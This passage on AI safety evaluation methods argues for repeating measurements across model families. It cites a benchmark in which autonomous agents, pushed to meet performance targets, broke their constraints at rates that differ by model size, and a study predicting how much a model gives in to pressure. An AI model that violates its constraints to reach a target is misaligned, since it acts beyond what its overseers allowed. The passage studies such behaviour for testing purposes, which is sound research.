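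The last test is to repeat the measurement on another family, using the same prompts and formula. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) shows that the effect of model size can change direction between families. It put agents under pressure to meet performance targets and compared a smaller and a larger model in each of two families. In 12.5% of the gpt-oss cases, the 20B model behaved safely and the 120B model did not. In 16.2% of the Qwen3.6 cases, the larger model behaved safely and the smaller one did not, while the reverse happened in only 1.2%. Two models per family are too few to fit a curve, but a researcher who had tested only one family could have generalized wrongly from it.

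Two model families with the same average trend may still fail on different prompts. Huang and Cai tried to predict how strongly the released Tülu-3 8B model would give in to pressure on each question, starting from its answers without pressure. Adding results from an earlier stage of the model's own post-training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while adding results from another model built on the same base removed only 19%. So even if a curve predicts the average rate in a new family, developers still have to test the new model on individual prompts to find which situations to fix.
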